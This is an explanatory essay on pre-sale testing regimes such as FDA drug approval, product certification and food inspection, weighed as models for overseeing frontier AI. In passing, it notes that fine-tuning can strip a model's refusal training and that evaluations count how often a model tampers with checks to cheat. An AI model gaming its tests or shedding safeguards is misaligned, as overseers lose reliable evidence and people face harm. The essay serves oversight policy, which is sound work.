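# Pre-market certification and testing regimes as models for AI oversight

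## Why products are checked before sale, and what an AI model is

Pre-market certification and testing regimes are the laws, standards and private institutions for checking a product before buyers can use it. For example, a drug company must run trials on patients before a pharmacy may stock a new pill, a laboratory overloads a toaster to see whether it catches fire, and a government inspector examines carcasses in a slaughterhouse. In most of these regimes, checks continue after the product goes on sale, and in some they begin only then.

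Since about 2023, researchers and policymakers have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence should go through similar checks before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, used the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its template. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states the complaint behind such proposals, that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Whether the older regimes are worth copying depends on the problem they solve, which is partly about information and partly about harm.

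### What the buyer cannot see

Sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how much damage that gap can do ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

In dollars, the example's cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so a car worth $1,000 to its owner is worth $1,500 to a buyer, and every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all the cars must sell at the same price. Suppose that price is $1,500. Owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $750 to their owners and $1,125 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,500. If the price drops to $1,125, the owners of the best remaining cars keep theirs too. The average car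 still for sale is then worth about $563 to its owner and about $844 to a buyer.

The same thing happens at every lower price. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 1.5 times that, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above $2,000, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. So no car sells. If buyers could see the quality and had the money, every car would sell, at an average gain of $500 per car.

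Honest sellers lose here as well as buyers, so they will often pay for believable proof of quality. Akerlof listed several ways to provide it. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by shopping elsewhere, and a licence shows that a doctor or barber has reached some level of skill. He also thought that government intervention could, in some cases, leave everyone better off.

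Brands work well for hamburgers because customers soon find out whether the food is good. They work much less well for a drug that ruins the liver of one patient in ten thousand, because neither the patient nor the doctor may ever connect the damage to the drug. Brands also don't help a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, because the pedestrian had no part in the sale.

### Why lawsuits are not enough

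The pedestrian can sue, and if courts made every firm pay in full for the harm it caused, firms would have reason to take care even without inspectors. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits look better when the firm understands its own risks better than any official could, and worse when the harm exceeds what the firm could pay or victims cannot trace it to its cause.

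*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. The firm therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a precaution that removes the danger, even though society would benefit.

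Rules also have a weakness, because the regulator often does not know how much care is worth taking. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone and that using both is generally better. Damages could not help the people killed in the drug disasters that led to modern drug law, and only a check before sale comes in time to protect a product's first victims.

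### Approval, certification, declaration, grade and rating

The strictest form of pre-sale checking is *approval regulation*, in which the seller must run required tests and a public authority decides from the results whether the product may go on sale. New prescription drugs are the standard example. Carpenter and Ting (2004), in *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, distinguish approval regulation from ordinary entry rules, such as a fee or a form, because the applicant has to prove a case and the regulator has discretion to reject it.

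Approval also changes the lemons problem. Akerlof's car owner knows what the car is worth, but in Carpenter and Ting's analysis the firm only has a better guess than the regulator about how good its product is. At each stage the firm can pay for another experiment, submit the product or give up, and both the firm and the regulator learn from the experiments. Firms with favorable private information and good early results tend to submit first, while firms with weaker products keep testing or withdraw. The prospect of refusal keeps the worst products from reaching the regulator, but it cannot screen out those that fall just short of the standard. Much of an approval regime's effect is therefore invisible, because it falls on products that are never submitted. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) add that a firm provides more information about its product when it faces an approval regulator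 than when it doesn't, which can raise buyers' confidence in the products that reach the market.

Most products face something lighter. *Conformity assessment* is the general name for any procedure that shows that a product, process or firm meets a written standard. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish its forms mainly by who makes the final statement:

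- With a *self-declaration*, the maker states, and takes legal responsibility for stating, that the product meets the standard. In the United States the maker of a computer keyboard with a cable can do this for the rules on radio interference.
- With *certification*, a third party makes the statement in writing. A wireless keyboard contains a transmitter, so a private certifier that the government has approved must certify it.

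The two keyboards illustrate how regulators choose between a declaration and certification. Carnahan and Phelps write that a declaration generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or those for which there are legal means to punish a false declaration or remove the product from the market. Certification costs more but gives more confidence, provided that the certifier is competent and independent. *Accreditation* is official recognition that a laboratory or certifier is both.

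Either way, the statement shows only that the product meets the standard. If the standard for a coffee pot covers the cord but not the heating element, a certified pot can still start a house fire. An approval authority, by contrast, can ask for evidence about a danger that no standard mentions.

Grades and ratings are mostly meant to inform. An inspector assigns a *grade* from a short official scale, using fixed criteria. A steak in an American supermarket, for example, may be Prime, Choice or Select. A *rating* is a published comparison of products, such as the stars given to new cars for how well they protect their occupants in a crash. A Select steak is legal to sell, and so is a car with few stars if it meets the separate legal minimum.

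### Before and after sale

Before a product is sold, testers check samples under conditions they chose, and they find only the problems that appear in the time available. They cannot show what happens when millions of people use the product carelessly for ten years. *Post-market surveillance* fills some of that gap. It involves collecting evidence of harm after the product is on sale, and giving somebody the power to change its label, restrict it or recall it. In certification, the term has a narrower meaning, taking certified products from the market and testing them again. The US Federal Communications Commission requires the bodies that certify radio devices to do this.

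Regulators usually combine checks before sale with checks after it. American rules for children's products, for example, use independent testing before sale along with market inspections, fines and recalls. The harder it is to withdraw a product quickly, the stricter the checks before sale need to be.

### Four questions for any regime

These regimes differ in what is tested and then allowed or refused, called the *regulated unit*. They also differ in who produces the evidence, who judges it, who pays for the judging, and what happens after a failure.

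The unit comes first because the other answers depend on it. A molecule is the same in every pill, so a trial of some pills is evidence about all of them, whereas a slaughterhouse can be clean on Monday and filthy on Thursday. Funding matters because a certifier that depends on fees from the firms it certifies has a reason to be lenient. The table gives the usual answers in the United States.

| Regime | Regulated unit | Who produces the evidence | Who judges, and who pays | What follows a failure |
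|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | One drug, for stated uses | The company, in required trials | The FDA judges; the company pays for the trials and part of the review | No sale; after approval, a new label or withdrawal |
| Food inspection and grading | The carcass, the batch and the plant | A government inspector on the spot, plus the plant's records | The inspector or grader judges; taxpayers fund basic inspection, and the producer pays for a grade | Condemned food or a stopped line; a low grade only lowers the price |
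| Product certification | A product design, and often the factory's output | A laboratory, from samples | A certifier judges; the maker pays | No mark, which blocks sale only where a law or a retailer demands one |
| Consumer rating | A product as sold | The rating body, often on items it buys itself | The rating body judges; subscribers, insurers or taxpayers pay | A bad score, and perhaps fewer sales |

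### What an AI model is

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, and a set of instructions for calculating with them. When a user types a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces the answer a fragment at a time.

A model's weights are set by training, not written by hand. The developer's computers have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text from an enormous collection, and after each batch of predictions they adjust the weights to make the right fragments slightly more likely. Much of what the model can do, from translating Portuguese to finding a fault in a program, comes out of this process without anyone having specified it. The developer therefore has to test the model to find out what it can do, because it cannot read this from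 the weights. The results may be surprising. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists fast and sometimes unpredictable jumps in capability among the features that make harm hard to foresee. Like the seller in Akerlof's account, the developer knows more about the product than the buyer does, but it still does not know enough about what the model can do.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A hospital might use it to make a model better at radiology reports. Fine-tuning can also undo the developer's training, so that a model that once refused to help with a weapon no longer refuses. It therefore matters who holds the weights. Some developers keep them on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet through an interface called an API. Others publish the weights,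 making an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and alter.

Most people use an AI model through a product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines one or more of OpenAI's GPT models with a chat window, standing instructions, filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as web search. Another company can build a legal drafting service or a customer help line on the same models. With the right software, a model becomes an *agent*, which carries out a task in many steps, using a browser or running programs. Each product can be safer or more dangerous than the model alone, and the developer can change the model without changing the product's name.

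One model serves so many uses because the user sets the task in ordinary language. A toaster would have to be redesigned to do a different job, while a language model needs only a different request. This avoids the need to build a separate system for each use, but the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that when many applications rest on one model, a single fault can spread through all of them. A drug's label lists what the drug is for, but no comparable list exists for a general-purpose model, so a tester has to decide which few of its uses to examine.

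Oversight proposals mostly concern *frontier models*, general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Brundage and colleagues set the cutoff at one year behind the best models.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and these need different set-ups. To measure programming ability, a tester might ask the model to repair several hundred faulty programs, run automatic checks on each repair and calculate the share that pass. To measure a tendency to cheat, the tester might set tasks that the model can complete either honestly or by tampering with the checks, and count how often it tampers. Either result applies only to the version of the model tested, with the tools and instructions it had. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software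 around it and as people use it differently.

### Who tests frontier models today

Developers test their own models under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Many also bring in private evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which looks for biological risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators have mostly worked through an API before release, with little view of how the developer uses the model internally. That began to change in 2026, when METR staff worked inside Anthropic and then, with Redwood Research, inside OpenAI. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models, and in 2026 the US government restricted the release of some models.

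## Drug approval: required trials and a government veto

Taking a new prescription drug from the laboratory to FDA approval usually requires a decade or more, and most candidates fail on the way.

### One drug's route to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has found a molecule that lowers blood pressure in rats. It first does laboratory and animal studies, which take two to six and a half years, according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, a medical reference for the public. The company then submits an investigational new drug application, which asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. The application contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the drug, the plans for the trials and details of the people who will run them.

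Reviewers have 30 days to respond, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. They can order a *clinical hold*, which delays or stops the trial, if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or if the file has too little information about the risk. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on how to improve the trial.

Three phases of human trials follow, and a fourth may come after approval. The figures below are the FDA's typical ones.

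| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, usually healthy volunteers | Several months | Find a dose the body tolerates | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and plan Phase III | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps | 25–30% |
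| IV | Several thousand patients | After approval | Watch for further harm | |

Multiplied together, these shares mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. In 2021, the biotechnology trade group BIO reported a similar rate, 7.9%, for 2011 to 2020. BIO found more failures in Phase I than the FDA's guide suggests and far fewer in Phase III, where 58% of drugs succeeded.

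The three phases take about seven years and the FDA's review up to a year, according to the MSD Manuals. The cost is less certain. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), by two FDA leaders, cites an estimate of $30 million to $150 million for a single large trial of the kind that decides an approval. Estimates for a whole drug are much higher because they include spending on drugs that fail and the cost of tying up investors' money for years. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) estimated a median of roughly $1 billion from companies' public accounts. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated an average of $2.6 billion from confidential data that ten drug companies supplied.

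If the blood pressure pill does well in Phase III, the company submits a new drug application, an enormous file with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. The FDA's review team includes a doctor, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist. After a two-month check that the file is complete, the agency aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six.

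The FDA often refuses to approve drugs. In April 2026 it rejected a skin cancer drug from the company Replimune, even though 34% of patients who took it with an existing drug, nivolumab, had responded. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the FDA believed the trial could not isolate what Replimune's drug had contributed, and wanted a trial with a control group.

The FDA approves a drug's label as well as the drug itself. The label lists the uses, doses and known risks, with the most serious risks in a black-bordered box at the top. The company may advertise the drug only for the uses on the label, although doctors may prescribe it for others. After approval, the company must pass reports of side effects on to the FDA, which can order more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

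### What counts as evidence

Blood pressure goes up and down by itself, and people tend to join a trial when theirs is high, so many of them would improve over the next three months even on a sugar pill. A company that gave its drug to 500 people and watched their blood pressure fall would therefore have little evidence that the drug worked.

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance for companies, explains how the agency interprets those terms. The requirement is meant to separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation.

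The usual solution is a control group, whose members take a placebo or an existing treatment. Patients are assigned to the groups at random. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their fitter patients, whose better health would make the drug look more effective than it is. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. In a *blinded* trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking which treatment, so their hopes cannot affect the results.

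The FDA sometimes accepts a comparison with patients outside the trial, such as people who had the same disease a few years earlier. It does so only when the two groups are very similar, the normal course of the disease is well known, and the drug's effect is too large for bias to explain.

A company must also name its main outcome and its method of analysis before it sees the results. Under the FDA's common threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. If the company could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report the best one, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Naming one outcome in advance keeps it at 2.5%.

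A trial can measure a *clinical endpoint*, which is how patients feel, function or survive, or a *surrogate endpoint*, which stands in for one of these. Patients cannot feel their blood pressure, for example, but it serves as a surrogate because long experience links lower pressure to fewer strokes. Surrogates allow smaller and shorter trials, but they mislead when their link to patients' health is weak.

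A statistically significant result may not be enough for approval. In a very large trial, even a benefit too small to matter to patients can be statistically significant, so the FDA also considers whether the effect is clinically meaningful. A well-designed trial can still fail because too many participants dropped out. A drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks, so a more dangerous drug may need to show a larger and more certain benefit.

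### How the law grew

The first national drug law, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs and made sellers disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. It did not require testing, and the government could act only once a drug was on sale. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress outlawed such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

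In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavor, appearance and smell of the mixture but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which meant a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol.

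The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could then start selling without the FDA's explicit approval if the agency did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe malformations in around 10,000 babies. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the safety data inadequate, and each request for more restarted the review period. She kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but some Americans still took it because the company had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, which the 1938 law allowed.

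Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Drugs now needed the FDA's explicit approval before going on sale, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Companies also needed the FDA's permission to test drugs on people, and had to report side effects after approval. The amendments also made companies prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide had been a safety disaster, but senators were already pressing for better evidence of effectiveness before the scandal, and it gave them the votes to require it.

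### From two trials to one

Because the 1962 law used the plural "investigations", the FDA generally took it to require at least two convincing trials. Requiring two makes statistical sense because an inert drug is much less likely to pass both by chance. Prasad and Makary put its chance of passing one trial at 250 in 10,000 and its chance of passing two at about 6 in 10,000.

The FDA made exceptions, and in 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial could be enough if other evidence supported it, as the law firm AGG recounts in *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation*. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals most often relied on one study. The change came earlier for cancer drugs. One drug developer told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since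 the 1990s.

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its center for vaccines and other biological products, made one trial plus supporting evidence the default for drug approval. They argued that a second trial matters most when companies test substances without knowing what they do, and that companies now often understand how a drug acts on the body. They also pointed out that a second trial doesn't fix a bad design, because two trials against an outdated treatment can both give the wrong answer. Their best example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. It worked so well that national death rates from the disease fell as doctors adopted it.

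A second trial protects patients more when fewer of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials, and each trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If half the drugs work, one trial passes 450 good drugs and about 13 useless ones, so roughly 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one in ten works, one trial passes 90 good drugs and about 23 useless ones, so the useless share is 20%. A second trial would cut that share below 1%, but it would also reject nine more of the good drugs.

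Imatinib shows what a well-understood drug can do, but many drugs with a plausible mechanism still fail in Phase III. The FDA takes account of this in its June 2026 draft guidance, warning that a single trial at the usual threshold may not be strict enough when the disease and the drug's mechanism are poorly understood. A company relying on one trial will generally need either strong support from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a similar disease, or an exceptionally persuasive trial with a serious outcome such as death. The FDA can still recommend a second trial, and it prefers one with a different design because a hidden flaw is then less likely to affect both.

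Prasad and Makary announced the policy in a medical journal, and critics objected to both the form of the announcement and its content. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the two men had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. In July, Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, said that two other journal articles by the pair were not statements of FDA policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). The one-trial article was not among them, and by then the FDA had issued its draft guidance.

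The FDA has also tried to review drugs faster. Under a program it announced in June 2025, the commissioner can award a voucher to a drug that serves national priorities, and the agency then aims to review it in one or two months. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the FDA, complained in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) that the program had no criteria set in advance and rewarded companies for agreeing with the administration. Diamantas replied that a voucher neither lowers the standard of evidence nor makes approval more likely.

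Other changes apply before human trials begin. In June, the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) clarified how much manufacturing data a first human trial needs, because some companies had been sending too much. The agency estimates that this can save a company 6 to 12 months. In September, it launched a pilot program that pairs drug companies with research institutions to start human trials sooner, according to Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026).

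When one public authority holds the veto, its politics affect its decisions, and the FDA was in turmoil while all this happened. DeGette says the 2025 government cuts eliminated 3,500 jobs there. Makary resigned in May 2026, and on November 30 the government named Sara Brenner to replace Diamantas, again as acting commissioner. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no permanent head before the president's term ends.

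### Why a veto changes what companies do

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the FDA's power comes from combining required tests with a veto. Either would be weaker alone. The FDA can insist on how companies run their trials because it needs the results to decide whether to approve a drug, and it can use those results to defend a refusal.

Combining required trials with a government veto changes how companies behave, partly because the regulator usually wants more proof than the company would want for itself. Suppose a company is 70% sure that its drug works and would make money by selling it now. Without a veto, it has little reason to pay $100 million for a trial that might prove it wrong. The veto forces it to run the trial or abandon the drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation therefore comes from the experiments rather than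 the decision itself.

The other reason is the company's future products. Patents run out, so a drug company earns more from new drugs than from old ones, and even a very profitable company depends on approvals it does not yet have. A good reputation with the FDA can improve a drug's chances and shorten the wait, while a company caught hiding one drug's side effect puts the approval of its later drugs at risk. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the argument, that most mathematical models omit this effect on later products because they follow a single product to a single decision.

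The same logic suggests that the threat is weakest for a company with only one product, which has no later approvals to lose. It also works only under certain conditions, and Carpenter and Ezell list those that hold for drugs:

- The law can say exactly what it regulates, which is a particular molecule.
- The companies that develop drugs are well known and not too numerous to watch.
- Regulators know most of the harms to look for. Liver damage, for instance, is common enough among drugs that there are standard ways to measure it.
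- It is hard to hide a trial, since it needs hospitals, doctors and a registered drug.
- It is hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, partly because insurers pay only for treatments they recognize.

The law creates some of these conditions. Companies register their molecules because they have to, and insurers can rely on the FDA's list because the FDA keeps one. The conditions also don't hold for dietary supplements, which people buy for their health even though they don't need approval. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether the benefits of approval regulation outweigh its drawbacks, even for drugs.

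### Knowledge as a product of the veto

Drawing on the law professor Amy Kapczynski, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also argues for the veto on the grounds that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, the FDA's main achievement is a body of evidence that the market had not produced on its own.

After the 1962 law, the FDA had to review the drugs it had let through since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to help. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, so long experience with a drug had evidently not been enough to show that it was ineffective.

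The FDA's files can also give a more accurate record of drug trials than medical journals do. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the two for 74 trials of antidepressants. Of the trials published in journals, 94% appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's analysis found that 51% of all 74 had. Companies had left many of the failed trials unpublished or had made them look like successes in print, but they could not withhold them from the agency that was deciding whether to approve their drugs.

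The veto is only partly responsible for rigorous drug trials. Scientists invented the methods, and the law made them routine for companies that might not otherwise have used them. British researchers ran the famous randomized trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in the 1940s, well before American law required such trials. Carpenter and Ezell trace part of the FDA's system of phases to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute. Trial results can also reach the public late. Kaplan found that, on average, they took longer to appear than the one year the law allows.

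### What approval misses

A Phase III trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a serious safety problem that became clear only after approval. Together, these products had 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 other public safety notices. Half of them had their first problem within about four years of approval.

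Only three products left the market, and a new warning is often a sign that surveillance has worked, so the 32% is not the share of approvals that were mistakes. But problems were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline or through accelerated approval, which suggests that some of them resulted from approving drugs quickly.

Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, shows how slowly surveillance can work. The FDA approved it in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether the difference arose because Vioxx was causing heart attacks or because naproxen was preventing them. Merck favored the second explanation. The FDA could not order a new warning and had to negotiate one, which took until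 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 among 1,299 on placebo. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Merck had reason to protect its standing with the FDA because it had plenty of future drugs to get approved, but this did not make it act sooner. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and new studies after approval.

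*Accelerated approval*, which dates from 1992, relies more on evidence gathered after approval. The FDA approves a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, and the company promises a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 such approvals for cancer drugs between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had confirmed a benefit for fewer than half.

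The most disputed case is aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 Biogen stopped two identical Phase III trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. When the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021, because it cleared protein deposits called amyloid from the brain, and gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm that this helped patients. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, in effect requiring the evidence of benefit that the FDA had agreed to wait for. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before the confirming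 trial had finished.

Follow-up studies promised at approval often come late or not at all. Moore and Furberg (2014) found that five years after the FDA approved 20 new drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies it had called for. The drugs given a faster review also had less evidence at approval, with a median of 104 patients taking the drug in the main trials of whether it worked, compared with 580 for the rest.

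These figures fit the AI Now Institute's judgment that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Before approval, each month without data costs the company a month of sales. After approval, the company can sell the drug without producing more data, and a bad trial result could end those sales. Wanting future approvals should push companies to finish their studies, but the 59 unfinished studies suggest that this incentive is much weaker. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still needs that approval.

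## Food inspection and grading

Food regulators rely less than drug regulators on a single approval before sale and more on repeated inspections, because a meat plant has to be clean every day.

### Four checks on one dinner

Four separate systems may stand behind a dinner of steak and melon in a Los Angeles restaurant, and they check different things.

Congress made meat inspection compulsory in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in Chicago's meat plants. A commercial slaughterhouse cannot sell its meat unless government inspectors have examined the animals before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. The inspectors, most of whom work for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), are in the plant whenever it slaughters. They rely on sight, touch and smell, along with the plant's records and some laboratory samples.

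The steak's quality grade is voluntary. The meat company pays a different branch of the USDA to send a grader, who looks mainly at the animal's age and the flecks of fat in the rib muscle. The grades Prime, Choice and Select predict how tender and juicy the meat will be. They don't measure bacteria, so a Prime steak can make people as sick as an ungraded one.

A county inspector grades a restaurant's hygiene by visiting unannounced about twice a year, working through a checklist and deducting points for each violation. The inspector then converts the total into a letter grade, which the restaurant displays in its window.

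The only check on the melon may have been a *private audit* of the farm that packed it. The FDA oversees fruit and vegetables, but it rarely visits most food businesses. Under a 2011 law, it has to inspect high-risk food plants only once every three years and other plants once every five. Large retailers therefore require their suppliers to hire a private auditor, who spends a few hours checking the premises and records against a list and gives a score. A bad score has no legal force, but the supplier can lose customers because of it.

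### Checking the process instead of the product

For most of the twentieth century, meat inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which could reveal a diseased cow but not bacteria. In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain, made from beef that had passed inspection, infected more than 700 people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died.

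Testing the finished meat would not have solved the problem. Suppose one package in 1,000 is contaminated and a plant tests 60 of them. There is about a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) that all 60 are clean and the plant misses the contamination. It would have to test about 3,000 packages for a 95% chance of finding a bad one, and it can't sell the packages it opens for testing.

The food company Pillsbury had faced this problem in the 1960s while making food for astronauts with NASA and the US Army. Its solution became *hazard analysis and critical control points* (HACCP), a method of controlling the production steps where food can become dangerous or be made safe. In 1996 the USDA ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt it.

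A plant that makes cooked chicken strips, for example, first lists what could go wrong, including salmonella in the raw meat. It then finds the steps where it can control each hazard, called *critical control points*. For salmonella, this is the oven. The plant sets a *critical limit* there, such as 165°F at the center of the thickest strip. Workers measure and record the temperature of each batch. If a batch falls short, they cook it again or throw it away, and find out why it fell short. Somebody also checks regularly that the thermometers are accurate and that the plan works. Government inspectors can read the records for the days when they were not watching the oven.

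A correct processing temperature is better evidence that a whole batch is safe than a clean sample, which mostly shows that the sample itself is safe. But monitoring the process depends on a complete list of hazards and honest records. It can also be hard to tell whose process failed. The USDA tried to shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, after it repeatedly failed salmonella tests, but in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not do so because of those failures. The salmonella might have come from meat the company had bought from other plants, all of which had passed inspection.

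### Did restaurant grades prevent illness?

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put inspection grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this sudden change to study what happens when customers can see a grade.

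The study found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before 1998 a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score, but afterward an A brought in about 5% more than a B. The fall in hospital admissions mattered most because it was evidence that restaurants had cleaned their kitchens. Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more generous once a letter was at stake, but that would not have reduced admissions.

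Jin and Leslie estimated the grades' effect on illness by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. They also compared these admissions with those for digestive disorders that food doesn't cause, in case Los Angeles hospitals had started admitting fewer patients of every kind. The method works only if, without grades, illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state.

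The study became a standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after it appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader began by assuming the study's result was correct. While planning a randomized trial of grades around Seattle, they found that hospital admissions there varied too much from year to year for them to detect even a 20% drop. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

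The longer record included a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, mostly from contaminated eggs, that peaked around 1994 and 1995. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so it covered the decline but not the rise. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Ho and his co-authors then ran a *placebo test*. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The imaginary grades appeared to reduce admissions by about a quarter, much as the real grades had appeared to in Los Angeles.

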